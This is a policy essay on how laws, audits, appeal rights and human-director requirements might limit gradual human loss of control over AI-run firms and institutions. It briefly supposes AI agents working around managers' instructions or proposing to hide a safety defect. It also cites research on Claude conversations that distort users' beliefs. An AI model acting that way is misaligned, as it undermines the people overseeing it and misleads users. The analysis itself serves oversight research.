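A firm could test whether its managers still influence purchasing by changing their instructions. The managers might tell the AI purchasing agent to prefer local suppliers and then check whether the orders change. If they do, the managers still have influence, even if they sign every order without reading it. If the agent finds ways around the instruction, or the firm has to withdraw it because rivals undercut its prices, the managers have lost influence. Reviewing individual orders would not distinguish these cases.

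### What no single review covers

A reviewer can have a real choice and still see only the options that the AI selected. An AI purchasing agent might compare 200 suppliers and show the manager three. If she picks the second instead of the agent's favourite, the firm's records will show that human judgement changed the outcome, but not whether she would have preferred one of the other 197. Her *p* looks higher than it is, because the agent had already ruled out most of the suppliers.

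Reviewing each decision also leaves out the decision to hand another function to AI. When a finance director gives pricing to an agent, she makes a human decision about how the firm is organised, so there is no AI output to review. Her best evidence may be a record showing that reviewers changed only 2% of the purchasing agent's proposals last year. Careful review can therefore speed up delegation by producing the record that justifies the next step. Keeping a human in command would in theory cover such steps, but even this can be read narrowly, as covering more than a single decision but less than the whole firm. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the AI Act, takes it to mean control over one system's overall behaviour, such as whether a tool for awarding pay rises keeps to a set level of parity.

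The power to override an AI is also less useful if nobody can do the work without it. A manager who rejects the AI purchasing agent's proposal needs someone who knows the suppliers and can negotiate with them. If those people have left, all she can do is ask the agent for another proposal. Firms can reach this point without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. These companies are all Anthropic's customers, so they may not be typical. But if a firm stops replacing the people who leave a department, it may lose the ability to run that department without AI within a few years, and the records of individual reviews will not show this loss.

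### Review time as a ceiling on AI decisions

The best argument that a duty to review each decision can limit total delegation is that human time is scarce. If every AI decision needs at least *m* minutes of a person's attention, and reviewers have *T* minutes a day between them, AI can make at most *T*/*m* decisions a day, however fast the computers are.

A country with 500,000 trained reviewers, each working six hours a day and spending six minutes per decision, could review 30 million decisions a day. If 50 million adults each had an agent that made 20 purchases, bookings or payments a day, the agents would make a billion such decisions a day. A law that required at least six minutes of review for each one would stop 97% of them or send them back to people.

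Evidence from Anthropic suggests that human attention can become the limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If the company required them to read it all, their agents' output could only double before reading took up the whole week. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a human.

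Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see and by monitoring whole pipelines instead of reading everything, and no law stops them from doing so. Their response shows how quickly people will look for ways around a limit on delegation, even at a company that worries publicly about losing control of AI.

A working ceiling would also keep institutions dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the main reason institutions serve people's interests. If the law required human time for every loan, a strike by reviewers would stop a bank from lending, even if the reviewers seldom disagreed with the model.

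A minimum review time limits the number of decisions AI can make, but does not directly limit AI's share of all decisions. Suppose 100 officials decide benefit claims by hand, taking 30 minutes over each, and so decide 1,600 claims in an eight-hour day. If AI proposes the decisions and each review must take at least six minutes, 20 officials can review all 1,600 claims, so the ministry can hand the whole function to AI and still comply. If all 100 officials work as reviewers, they can cover 8,000 claims a day, so the minimum does not constrain the ministry until the number of claims has grown fivefold. To stop the handover of existing work, the minimum review time would have to be close to the time it takes to decide a claim from scratch, which would remove most of the reason for using AI.

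The ceiling is therefore more useful against rapid growth in AI activity than against the replacement of people in work they already do. It could still slow relative disempowerment, in which AI-run activity grows until human activity is a small part of the total. For that, several conditions would have to hold:

- AI systems must be unable to act until a person has spent the required time. In Principle notes that the AI Act obliges providers to make oversight possible, but does not expressly oblige them to build systems that cannot run without it.
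- Each decision must need its own review. If a manager can approve a rule once and an agent can then apply it a million times, the ceiling limits only the number of rules.
- The duty must cover almost every function. Otherwise firms will expand their use of AI in whatever the law leaves out.
- Reviewers' tools must not do the reviewing for them. In Principle would let machines supply an overseer with information, as long as she remains aware of how the system is operating, but it is hard to say when a good summary has replaced that awareness.
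- More important decisions must need more time. A five-year investment plan counts as one decision, and six minutes of review would hardly delay it.

Existing law does not meet these conditions. *In Principle* accepts that real oversight will make many AI systems operate less effectively and might stop some altogether. It treats this as a consequence of keeping people aware of what the systems do. A legislator who wanted to limit total delegation would have to make the slowdown a purpose of the law and defend it to applicants who had to wait longer for loans and benefits.

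### What surveys and usage data measure

To know whether any limit works, governments would need to measure how much people have delegated. Financial regulators in the United Kingdom come closest. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey firms' use of AI every two years, and published their latest results on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 answered detailed questions about agents. Among these 105:

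- 80% used agents to support human decisions;
- 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules;
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions;
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time.

Firms were especially cautious about sensitive activities. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. This is good evidence that most financial firms have not yet formally handed their main decisions to AI agents.

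The 2% is a share of firms, whereas the regulators' 2024 survey counted uses of AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that one in 50 AI uses in 2024 was fully autonomous, that 55% involved some automated decision-making, and that 24% of those were semi-autonomous. The two surveys don't show that full autonomy has stayed at the same level, because a firm with one autonomous agent and a firm with 500 would count equally in the 2026 figure. The regulators also caution against directly comparing AI adoption across the surveys, because the respondents and the scope have changed.

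The categories also describe the role a firm assigns to people, which may differ from the influence those people have. A bank whose staff change 40% of an agent's recommendations and a bank whose staff change 2% would both report using agents for decision support. Many firms may not know how often their staff change recommendations. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

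Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence by classifying how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a complete task, such as translating a document, or mostly passes back corrections. In augmented conversations, people work with Claude more closely, for example by learning from it or developing a piece of work together.

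The split between automation and augmentation on the Claude website has moved back and forth rather than steadily towards automation. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), augmentation made up 57% of use in January 2025. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%, and that automation had overtaken augmentation. Anthropic's *Economic Research* shows augmentation ahead again by November, at 52% to 45%, and PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts it at 53% in February 2026.

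Data from the website leave out a good deal because people have been moving to products that work more independently. In the June report, Anthropic rated the AI's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the chat and office products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code had one human prompt.

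A shift from chat to agents can raise total automation even if people use each product as before. If 45% of chat conversations and 80% of agent sessions were automated, and agents' share of use rose from 10% to 50%, the automated share of all use would rise from 48.5% to 62.5%. The 80% is only an illustration, since Anthropic's main text gives no overall split for June.

The June report also has some evidence about weights. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those from the worst-paid third. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stay involved in the most valuable work. But the outputs for which users delegated the most, such as apps and websites, also tended to use the most computing power. More turns do not necessarily mean more influence, since a user may go back and forth with Claude for an hour and still accept its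 plan.

Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something closer to lost influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations. They searched for exchanges that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Such cases had become more frequent over time, and users rated these conversations more favourably than others. Even a low rate can affect many people if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of conversations. But the researchers measured the potential for harm in a conversation, and could not see what users later believed or did.

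Douglas and Duvenaud are also among the authors who, with Kulveit, proposed measures of gradual disempowerment. Few of these measures exist yet:

| Proposed measure | Nearest current evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Labour's share of GDP | National accounts do not show AI's contribution separately |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | The survey of UK financial firms | The number of decisions, their importance and how often people change them |
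| Amount of unsupervised AI spending | The share of those firms that expect agents to make trades or payments | Sums of money, and any sector outside finance |
| Depth of people's relationships with AI, and AI's influence on its users | The study by Sharma and colleagues | Other companies' products, and effects after the conversation |
| AI's role in law, policy and security | Scattered public registers | How much officials rely on the systems |

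Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how change in one area affects others, for instance when firms use AI to lobby their regulators. One of their open research questions is which thresholds, once crossed, would leave people unable to recover their influence. A government could limit delegation without knowing those thresholds, but it would be guessing how strict to be.

Better figures on firms seem achievable. A regulator could ask a bank how many decisions its AI proposed in each function, how many of those decisions staff changed, and how much money the decisions involved. The amount of money would roughly indicate a decision's importance, but it would undervalue decisions that matter for other reasons, such as which laws to lobby for. The bank could also inflate the number of changes by having staff make trivial edits, so the regulator would need to inspect a sample of the changes.

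### Tools for whole organisations and sectors

The law already provides for public registers of AI systems, but mostly for purposes other than tracking delegation. Once the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, public authorities will have to record their use of high-risk systems in the EU database, but a benefits system that handles 300 claims a year could have much the same entry as one that handles three million. To track delegation, a register would need to include how many decisions each system makes and how many of them people change. It would also have to cover functions that the Act does not list as high-risk, such as purchasing. The EU already requires a similarly broad register of dependence on technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to record all their contracts with these suppliers and identify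 those that support critical or important functions.

Impact assessments require more of an organisation. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They will have to state how often they intend to use the system and, as In Principle points out, how they will carry out human oversight. But they will assess one system at a time, and although they must notify the authority of the result, they need not wait for its approval. An agency could therefore automate 20 functions and file a satisfactory assessment for each. To address total delegation, an assessment would have to cover the whole agency and state which functions its staff could still perform without AI, and somebody would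 need the power to refuse further systems.

Works councils, which represent employees within a firm, have such a power in some cases. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The agreement requirement is one of the few legal mechanisms that apply before a firm delegates a function.

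However, this right applies only to technology that the employer could use to monitor employees. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not use those accounts to monitor staff. An employer planning a major reorganisation must consult the council and negotiate compensation, but can go ahead without its agreement. Lawmakers could extend the council's veto to any transfer of a whole function to AI, but councils answer to current employees, who might accept automation in return for guaranteed jobs. If firms adapt to AI mainly by hiring less, as Anthropic's interviewees described, the people who lose most are future applicants, who cannot vote in council elections.

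The clearest legal model for limiting total delegation comes from finance. In 2014 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. Each loan was legal, and a clerk reviewing it might find nothing wrong. The committee limited their share because too many could endanger the economy.

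No comparable limit exists for delegation to AI, but a regulator could let AI propose at most 70% of a bank's lending decisions and require people to make the other 30% without it. If the reviewers changed only 2% of the AI's proposals, human influence over lending would be 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.31, compared with 0.02 if AI proposed everything. Unlike a duty to review, the limit would preserve some human influence even if the reviewers paid no attention. It would also keep some staff practiced at making lending decisions and give the bank human decisions to compare with the AI's.

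Requiring clerks to decide a share of cases without AI could cause many more errors. If the model were right 99% of the time and a clerk working alone 85% of the time, sending 3,000 of 10,000 daily applications to clerks would produce 450 errors in those 3,000 cases instead of 30. Another 420 applicants a day would get wrong decisions, while the benefit would be spread across society and hard to demonstrate. The requirement would be easier to defend for decisions with no agreed right answer, such as how a bank divides its lending between households and data centres. The regulator would also have to decide whether a clerk who asked a chatbot for advice counted as working without AI.

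Financial authorities have begun to examine AI across the whole sector, though for a different reason. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment considered what could happen when agents at many firms react to similar information or deal with one another. The committee was worried about volatile markets and shortages of cash. The Bank's AI Consortium planned a report for this year on a related risk, the sector's dependence on a few model suppliers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). This dependence appears to be growing. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Banking rules already limit how much a bank may lend to a single borrower,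 and regulators could similarly limit how many important functions rely on one AI supplier. That would make a supplier's failure less dangerous, but a bank that divided its work among five suppliers might depend on AI just as much.

A more direct safeguard is to test whether an organisation can run without its AI. Existing laws require parts of such a test. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to have, and test, exit plans for the technology suppliers behind their critical or important functions. British rules require banks to show that they can keep disruption to important services within set limits during severe but plausible events. But a bank can satisfy such rules by switching to another supplier's AI, so compliance does not show that its staff could do the work without AI.

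A stricter test would require the bank to turn off all AI in one function for a week and count how much of the essential work its staff completed. The regulator might require staff to process only urgent payments and the most pressing loan applications, since full capacity would be an unreasonable standard, especially if AI had multiplied the volume of work. The bank would need enough trained people, records they could read, and regular practice, all of which cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The test would also need to cover the systems that feed the function, since a loan officer who works by hand from an AI's summary of the applicant's finances still relies on AI.

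## Rights to refuse or appeal an automated decision

Rights to refuse or appeal an automated decision rely on a bank's customers to use them, whereas a cap on the bank's automated lending would need a regulator to set and enforce it. A customer who dislikes a decision can bring a human into it. Such rights are cheap to administer because people spend time only on disputed cases, but the amount of human judgement they preserve depends on how many customers use them.

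### From notice to remedy

The best-known of these rights is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions. European data-protection authorities read the article the same way, so a firm must comply even if no customer objects.

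Suppose a bank's website refuses a woman a loan within seconds. Her first difficulty is finding out that software made the decision. When the bank collects her data, it must tell her about automated decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences, but it will probably do so in a privacy notice she never reads.

She can then ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand to know, in terms they can understand, how the system used their personal data to reach its result. A copy of the algorithm is not enough, but it may be sufficient to show how different data would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the woman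 had earned €300 more a month. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must disclose it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Her options depend on which exception the bank relies on. If the bank relies on her consent, she can refuse the automated decision beforehand. If the decision is necessary for the contract, she cannot refuse it, but Article 22 lets her appeal afterwards by asking for a human to intervene, giving her side and contesting the result.

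If the bank ignores her, she can complain to the data-protection authority, or sue and claim damages. None of this entitles her to the loan. A proper review may end in the same refusal, and by then she may have missed the purchase she wanted the money for.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to a person. The Court of Justice considered one version of this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), where a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would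 have no duty to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

This test depends on how the score affects the outcome, not on who signs the decision. A bank's decisions might therefore still fall under Article 22 even though the clerk reverses two refusals in 1,000. But the Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which judges had to assess the quality of human review. Four Uber drivers had lost their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

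A reviewer may also have the authority to overrule an AI but no longer have the skill to know when she should, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* warns. A court could easily confirm her authority, but it would be much harder to establish that she had lost the skill.

The word "solely" also means that Article 22 no longer applies if the bank's clerk reviews the application properly, so the applicant loses her right under it to contest the result. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which EU member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids this problem for borrowers. They can ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing, even if a person also took part in it.

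### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

Recent laws outside the EU mostly let firms automate first and give people some recourse afterwards.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | In force since February 2026 |
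| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Decisions without human involvement on lending, housing, education, work or healthcare | Opt out, with exceptions | Firms must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions that automated tools materially influence | Correct data and request human review after an adverse outcome | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

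The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has largely reversed it. Firms no longer need one of the three exceptions and can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a government could demand better review or accept weaker review without passing another Act.

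California comes closest to a true right to refuse, because businesses must tell people before using automated decision tools on them and let them opt out. But a business can withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It can also withhold the opt-out for some decisions on hiring, admissions and work allocation if the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the tool's output considers it with other relevant information and can change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered tools that substantially helped a person decide, but the state's privacy agency dropped that provision in 2025.

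Colorado's new law, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), applies more broadly. A tool need only "materially influence" a decision, so consumers keep their rights even if a human signs off on it. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a firm must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. Consumers can also correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review.

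According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, companies must offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. A consumer who gets a poor review therefore cannot sue under it. If AI makes human staff rare and expensive, companies may find it easier to argue that human review is not commercially reasonable. The right could then weaken without any change to the law's wording.

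The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing. Like the EU's exemption for preparatory tasks, this exclusion makes sense only while the reviewer looks beyond the summary. Colorado had passed a more demanding AI law in 2024, but replaced it weeks before it was due to start, so it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the replacement.

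### The EU's plan to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a data-law package separate from the omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties. The main change concerns decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. At present, the fact that a human could decide equally well can count against the claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, a human alternative alone would not defeat that claim.

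Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposal to the Uber case. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who wrote the study, think Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though people could have done the work. Drivers could still have asked for human intervention afterwards, so the proposal would weaken their right to refuse more than their right to appeal.

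The Commission also wanted to rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states were divided. The Council, which represents their governments, dropped the change in its first draft, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A narrower version returned in the April draft. According to an explanatory note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that draft keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. The June draft, Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), includes the same clarification.

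Another part of the package could make it harder to get an explanation. It would give firms broader grounds to refuse requests for personal data, and an employer might argue that a worker wanted the data for an employment dispute rather than to protect her privacy. The Council's April note refers more narrowly to requests made with an abusive intention. Uber and Ola drivers used personal data requests to learn how software matched, priced and rated their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose some of this information.

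Article 22 has not yet changed. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has agreed its own position. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy provisions, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking*.

The Commission expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. A firm that can serve customers quickly by machine can also fairly object to having to show that no human could do it. But the current wording is one of the few places in the law where the availability of people is a reason not to automate.

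### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Figures on the use of Article 22 are scarce. There is much better data on appeals in American health insurance, but it does not separate denials that involved software from other denials.

In 2023, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, denied 19% of claims for care within their networks. According to KFF, a health-policy research organisation, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. Appeals to insurers therefore reversed at most about 44 of every 10,000 denials.

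People appealed more often in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled Americans. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 6.4% of requests to approve treatment in advance. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials and won at least partly in 81.7% of the appeals. Of every 10,000 denials, about 956 were at least partly reversed and 8,830 were never appealed. If appeals would have reversed even a quarter of those 8,830, patients missed more than twice as many reversals as they won.

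People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctor sends a missing document, so the success rate does not show that four in five denials were wrong. The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, make this mistake. They allege that an algorithm for predicting how long patients need care has an error rate of about 90%, because that share of appealed denials was reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would make appealed denials a poor guide to the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

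Patients rarely appeal for several reasons. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Others may be too ill, or owe too little to make the effort worthwhile. When few patients appeal, insurers have less incentive to avoid mistakes. If an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $500 and patients successfully appeal ten, it keeps $495,000. Laws that require a doctor to review denials do not depend on patients knowing their rights, because the review happens before patients have to do anything.

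If AI made every first decision in Medicare Advantage and appeals were the only human input, people would change about 0.6% of all outcomes at 2023 rates. The share is small because insurers approved most requests and patients appealed few of the denials. Human influence would be somewhat greater if insurers adjusted their models to avoid losing appeals. But people would hardly ever review a request that the AI wrongly approved, because patients don't appeal approvals.

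A right to appeal may make it easier to automate the first decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve qualified staff when users complain about the removal of a post. Verfassungsblog cites the argument that platforms may therefore automate everything before the complaint. This arrangement could be good for users, because platforms handle far too many posts for people to read, but it lets platforms delegate all moderation to software except the small part that users dispute.

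### Opting out as a collective action problem

Someone who opts out avoids the automated decision from the start. Opting out only works if a human service still exists, which depends partly on what other customers do.

Suppose a firm has a million customers, each of whom can save €5 a year by accepting its automated service. Each acceptance leads the firm to cut its human service slightly, with fewer staff and longer queues, which costs every customer €0.00001. A customer who accepts gains €5 and loses a thousandth of a cent, so accepting is the better choice for her whatever the others do. But if all million accept, the small losses add up to €10 each, and everyone is €5 worse off than if nobody had accepted.

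Each customer who accepts saves €5 but costs the other customers about €10 in total. A right to refuse does not solve this problem, because every customer in the example already has one. Using it means giving up €5 for the benefit of strangers, which most people understandably won't do.

The result depends on invented figures. If each acceptance cost every customer less than €0.000005, the total harm would be smaller than the saving, and everyone would be better off if all customers accepted. Nobody has measured this cost for a bank or a benefits office. Some customers may also place no value on the human service, especially if the automated one makes fewer mistakes.

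A human alternative is a shared good when most of its cost is fixed and people benefit from it without using it. A bank branch has to pay its rent and train its staff whether it serves 50 customers a day or 500. Customers who normally use the app still benefit from the branch when the app locks them out, and the bank may treat them better if they could easily switch. A private financial adviser who charges by the hour is not a shared good, because one client's decision to use a chatbot hardly affects what the next client pays, as long as enough clients remain for advisers to make a living.

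Fixed costs can also make the human service collapse. Suppose the firm's human team costs €1 million a year and only the people who use the team pay for it. With 100,000 users, each pays €10. If half leave, the rest pay €20, which drives more away. The last users, who may be elderly or have unusual cases, would face the highest price.

In other circumstances, a few refusals are enough to keep the service open. Suppose the firm keeps the team open, with no loss of quality, as long as 20,000 customers use it. The first 980,000 acceptances do no harm, but the next one closes the service. The 20,000 who refuse give up €100,000 between them and preserve something worth €10 million to all the customers combined. The firm could repay them in full by charging everyone ten cents. Without such an arrangement, each customer will hope that 20,000 others refuse, and nobody can see how near the service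 is to closing.

A small number of refusals could also keep staff in practice. Twenty clerks would each get 1,000 applications a year to decide without AI, though the applications of people who opt out may not be typical. But 98% of customers would still have accepted the automated service, so the refusals would preserve a human alternative and some skill while hardly reducing the total amount delegated to AI.

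The right to refuse is also limited to decisions about the person refusing, so a bank's customers cannot use it to challenge how the bank's AI divides lending between households and data centres.

### Rights that groups hold

A union can solve part of this problem by making the refusal collective. If a million customers could decide jointly whether to keep the human service, each would lose nothing by keeping it and €5 by giving it up, so they would vote to keep it. Customers rarely have an organisation that could arrange such a vote, but workers often do.

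The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate the account of a worker on a platform such as Uber. Workers' representatives can request a review of important decisions on a worker's behalf, and the platform must reply within two weeks. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated systems affect working conditions and involve representatives in the evaluation. A representative who sees the same fault in 500 complaints can challenge the system, even if each driver might take the fault for an isolated mistake.

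Group legal action can also reach beyond the people who complain. In 2020 the UK's Home Office withdrew a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, partly according to nationality, after a migrants' rights organisation challenged it in court. Individual appeals might have corrected thousands of refusals but left the tool in use. But litigation requires a legal fault. If a system is accurate and lawful, a group has no better case than an individual for keeping people in the process.

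A duty to keep a human channel open does not depend on a fault or on volunteers. In the example with fixed costs, the firm could charge every customer €1 to pay for the team. If each customer saved €5 by using the automated service, they would all be €4 better off and still have a human alternative. This works if 20 clerks can serve everyone who needs them and the law sets a standard of quality. Otherwise, a firm could comply by offering one telephone line with a three-hour queue.

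Such duties already exist in finance. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have given consumers a right to reach a human when a firm uses chatbots or similar tools to explain its products. The UK has a similar duty for cash, which also has fixed costs and falling use. Since September 2024, its financial regulator has required the largest banks to assess local gaps in access to cash and fill significant ones. People who pay by phone do not have to start using cash to keep a local cash machine.

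These measures do not limit the total amount of delegation either, because customers can still use the automated service. They protect the ability to return to human service. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that this ability is valuable, because people who cannot do without a system have little power over it. But a human service with 20 clerks would be far too small if a million customers suddenly needed it.

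### Whether there should be a general right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which deals mainly with decisions by the state. He examines four possible justifications: that humans are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state owes each person individual consideration, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He concludes that none supports a general right. Human officials are often inaccurate and give poor reasons, and a well-designed system can sometimes be more accurate and give better ones.

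Huq would instead give people a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A person could then challenge a benefits system as unreliable or discriminatory without asking for an official to replace it. The low appeal rates in health insurance support this approach, because a human review helps only the patient who asks for it, while correcting a faulty model also helps the 99% who never appeal.

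One reply is that some decisions should be made by a person who could face a similar one. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue this for criminal justice in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). Because a judge is subject to the criminal law and a machine is not, they argue that even a perfectly accurate machine could not replace her. This is persuasive for a prison sentence but much less so for a decision about a €10 phone contract. It supports reserving certain decisions for people, which is compatible with Huq's rejection of a general right to a human decision.

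Calibration also requires right answers to compare the system's predictions with, and no record shows whether a ministry was right to put one applicant's need for housing ahead of another's. The designers have to choose what the system should predict, and people could not use a right to good calibration to challenge that choice unless the right also covered the system's purpose.

The justification based on harm to third parties is the closest to gradual loss of control. If each automated decision makes human institutions slightly less capable, even accurate decisions can add up to a harm that no calibration test would detect. This is a good reply to Huq's alternative, but it does not justify the individual right, since the opt-out example shows that people may have such a right and still lose the human service. Huq also thinks the proper limits on machine decisions come from the technical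 limits of predictive tools. Those tools can do much more now than when he wrote in 2020, so the same limits would protect fewer human roles.

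## Laws that require human directors and licensed professionals

A natural-person requirement, which allows only a human being to hold a certain office or licence, applies whether or not anyone complains, whereas a right to a human decision preserves human roles only if people use it. These requirements also cover functions that the AI Act's list leaves out. For example, the heating company's strategy agent is not a high-risk system, but in many countries the company must still have a human director.

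### What a human director is for

Suppose AI agents run a heating company and one human director remains. She signs the accounts and the largest contracts, so banks and regulators know whom to contact. If she breaches her duties, the company can sue her. A court can disqualify her from running companies or imprison her for fraud, but these penalties mean little for software that its owner can delete and reinstall.

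If a company's AI agents propose to hide a safety defect, a human director can withhold her signature, resign or go to the police. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people partly because they depended on people who could refuse in these ways. Having one human director preserves a little of that dependence, though not much if the owner can quickly replace her.

A law requiring human directors does not specify how much they must decide, so a director's oversight can exist in name only, just as a clerk's can.

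### Director rules in Delaware, the United Kingdom and Germany

Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person. This matters because so many American companies choose Delaware law. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in the state, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

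The United Kingdom has a less strict rule. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company needs at least one director who is a natural person aged 16 or over, and its other directors may be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with exceptions, but governments did not bring the ban into force for years afterwards. Since November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity to the companies register, which makes it harder to register a fictitious person.

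German law is the strictest of the three. Every managing director of a private company (GmbH) and every member of a public company's management board must be a natural person with full legal capacity. A conviction for offences such as serious fraud bars someone from these posts for five years.

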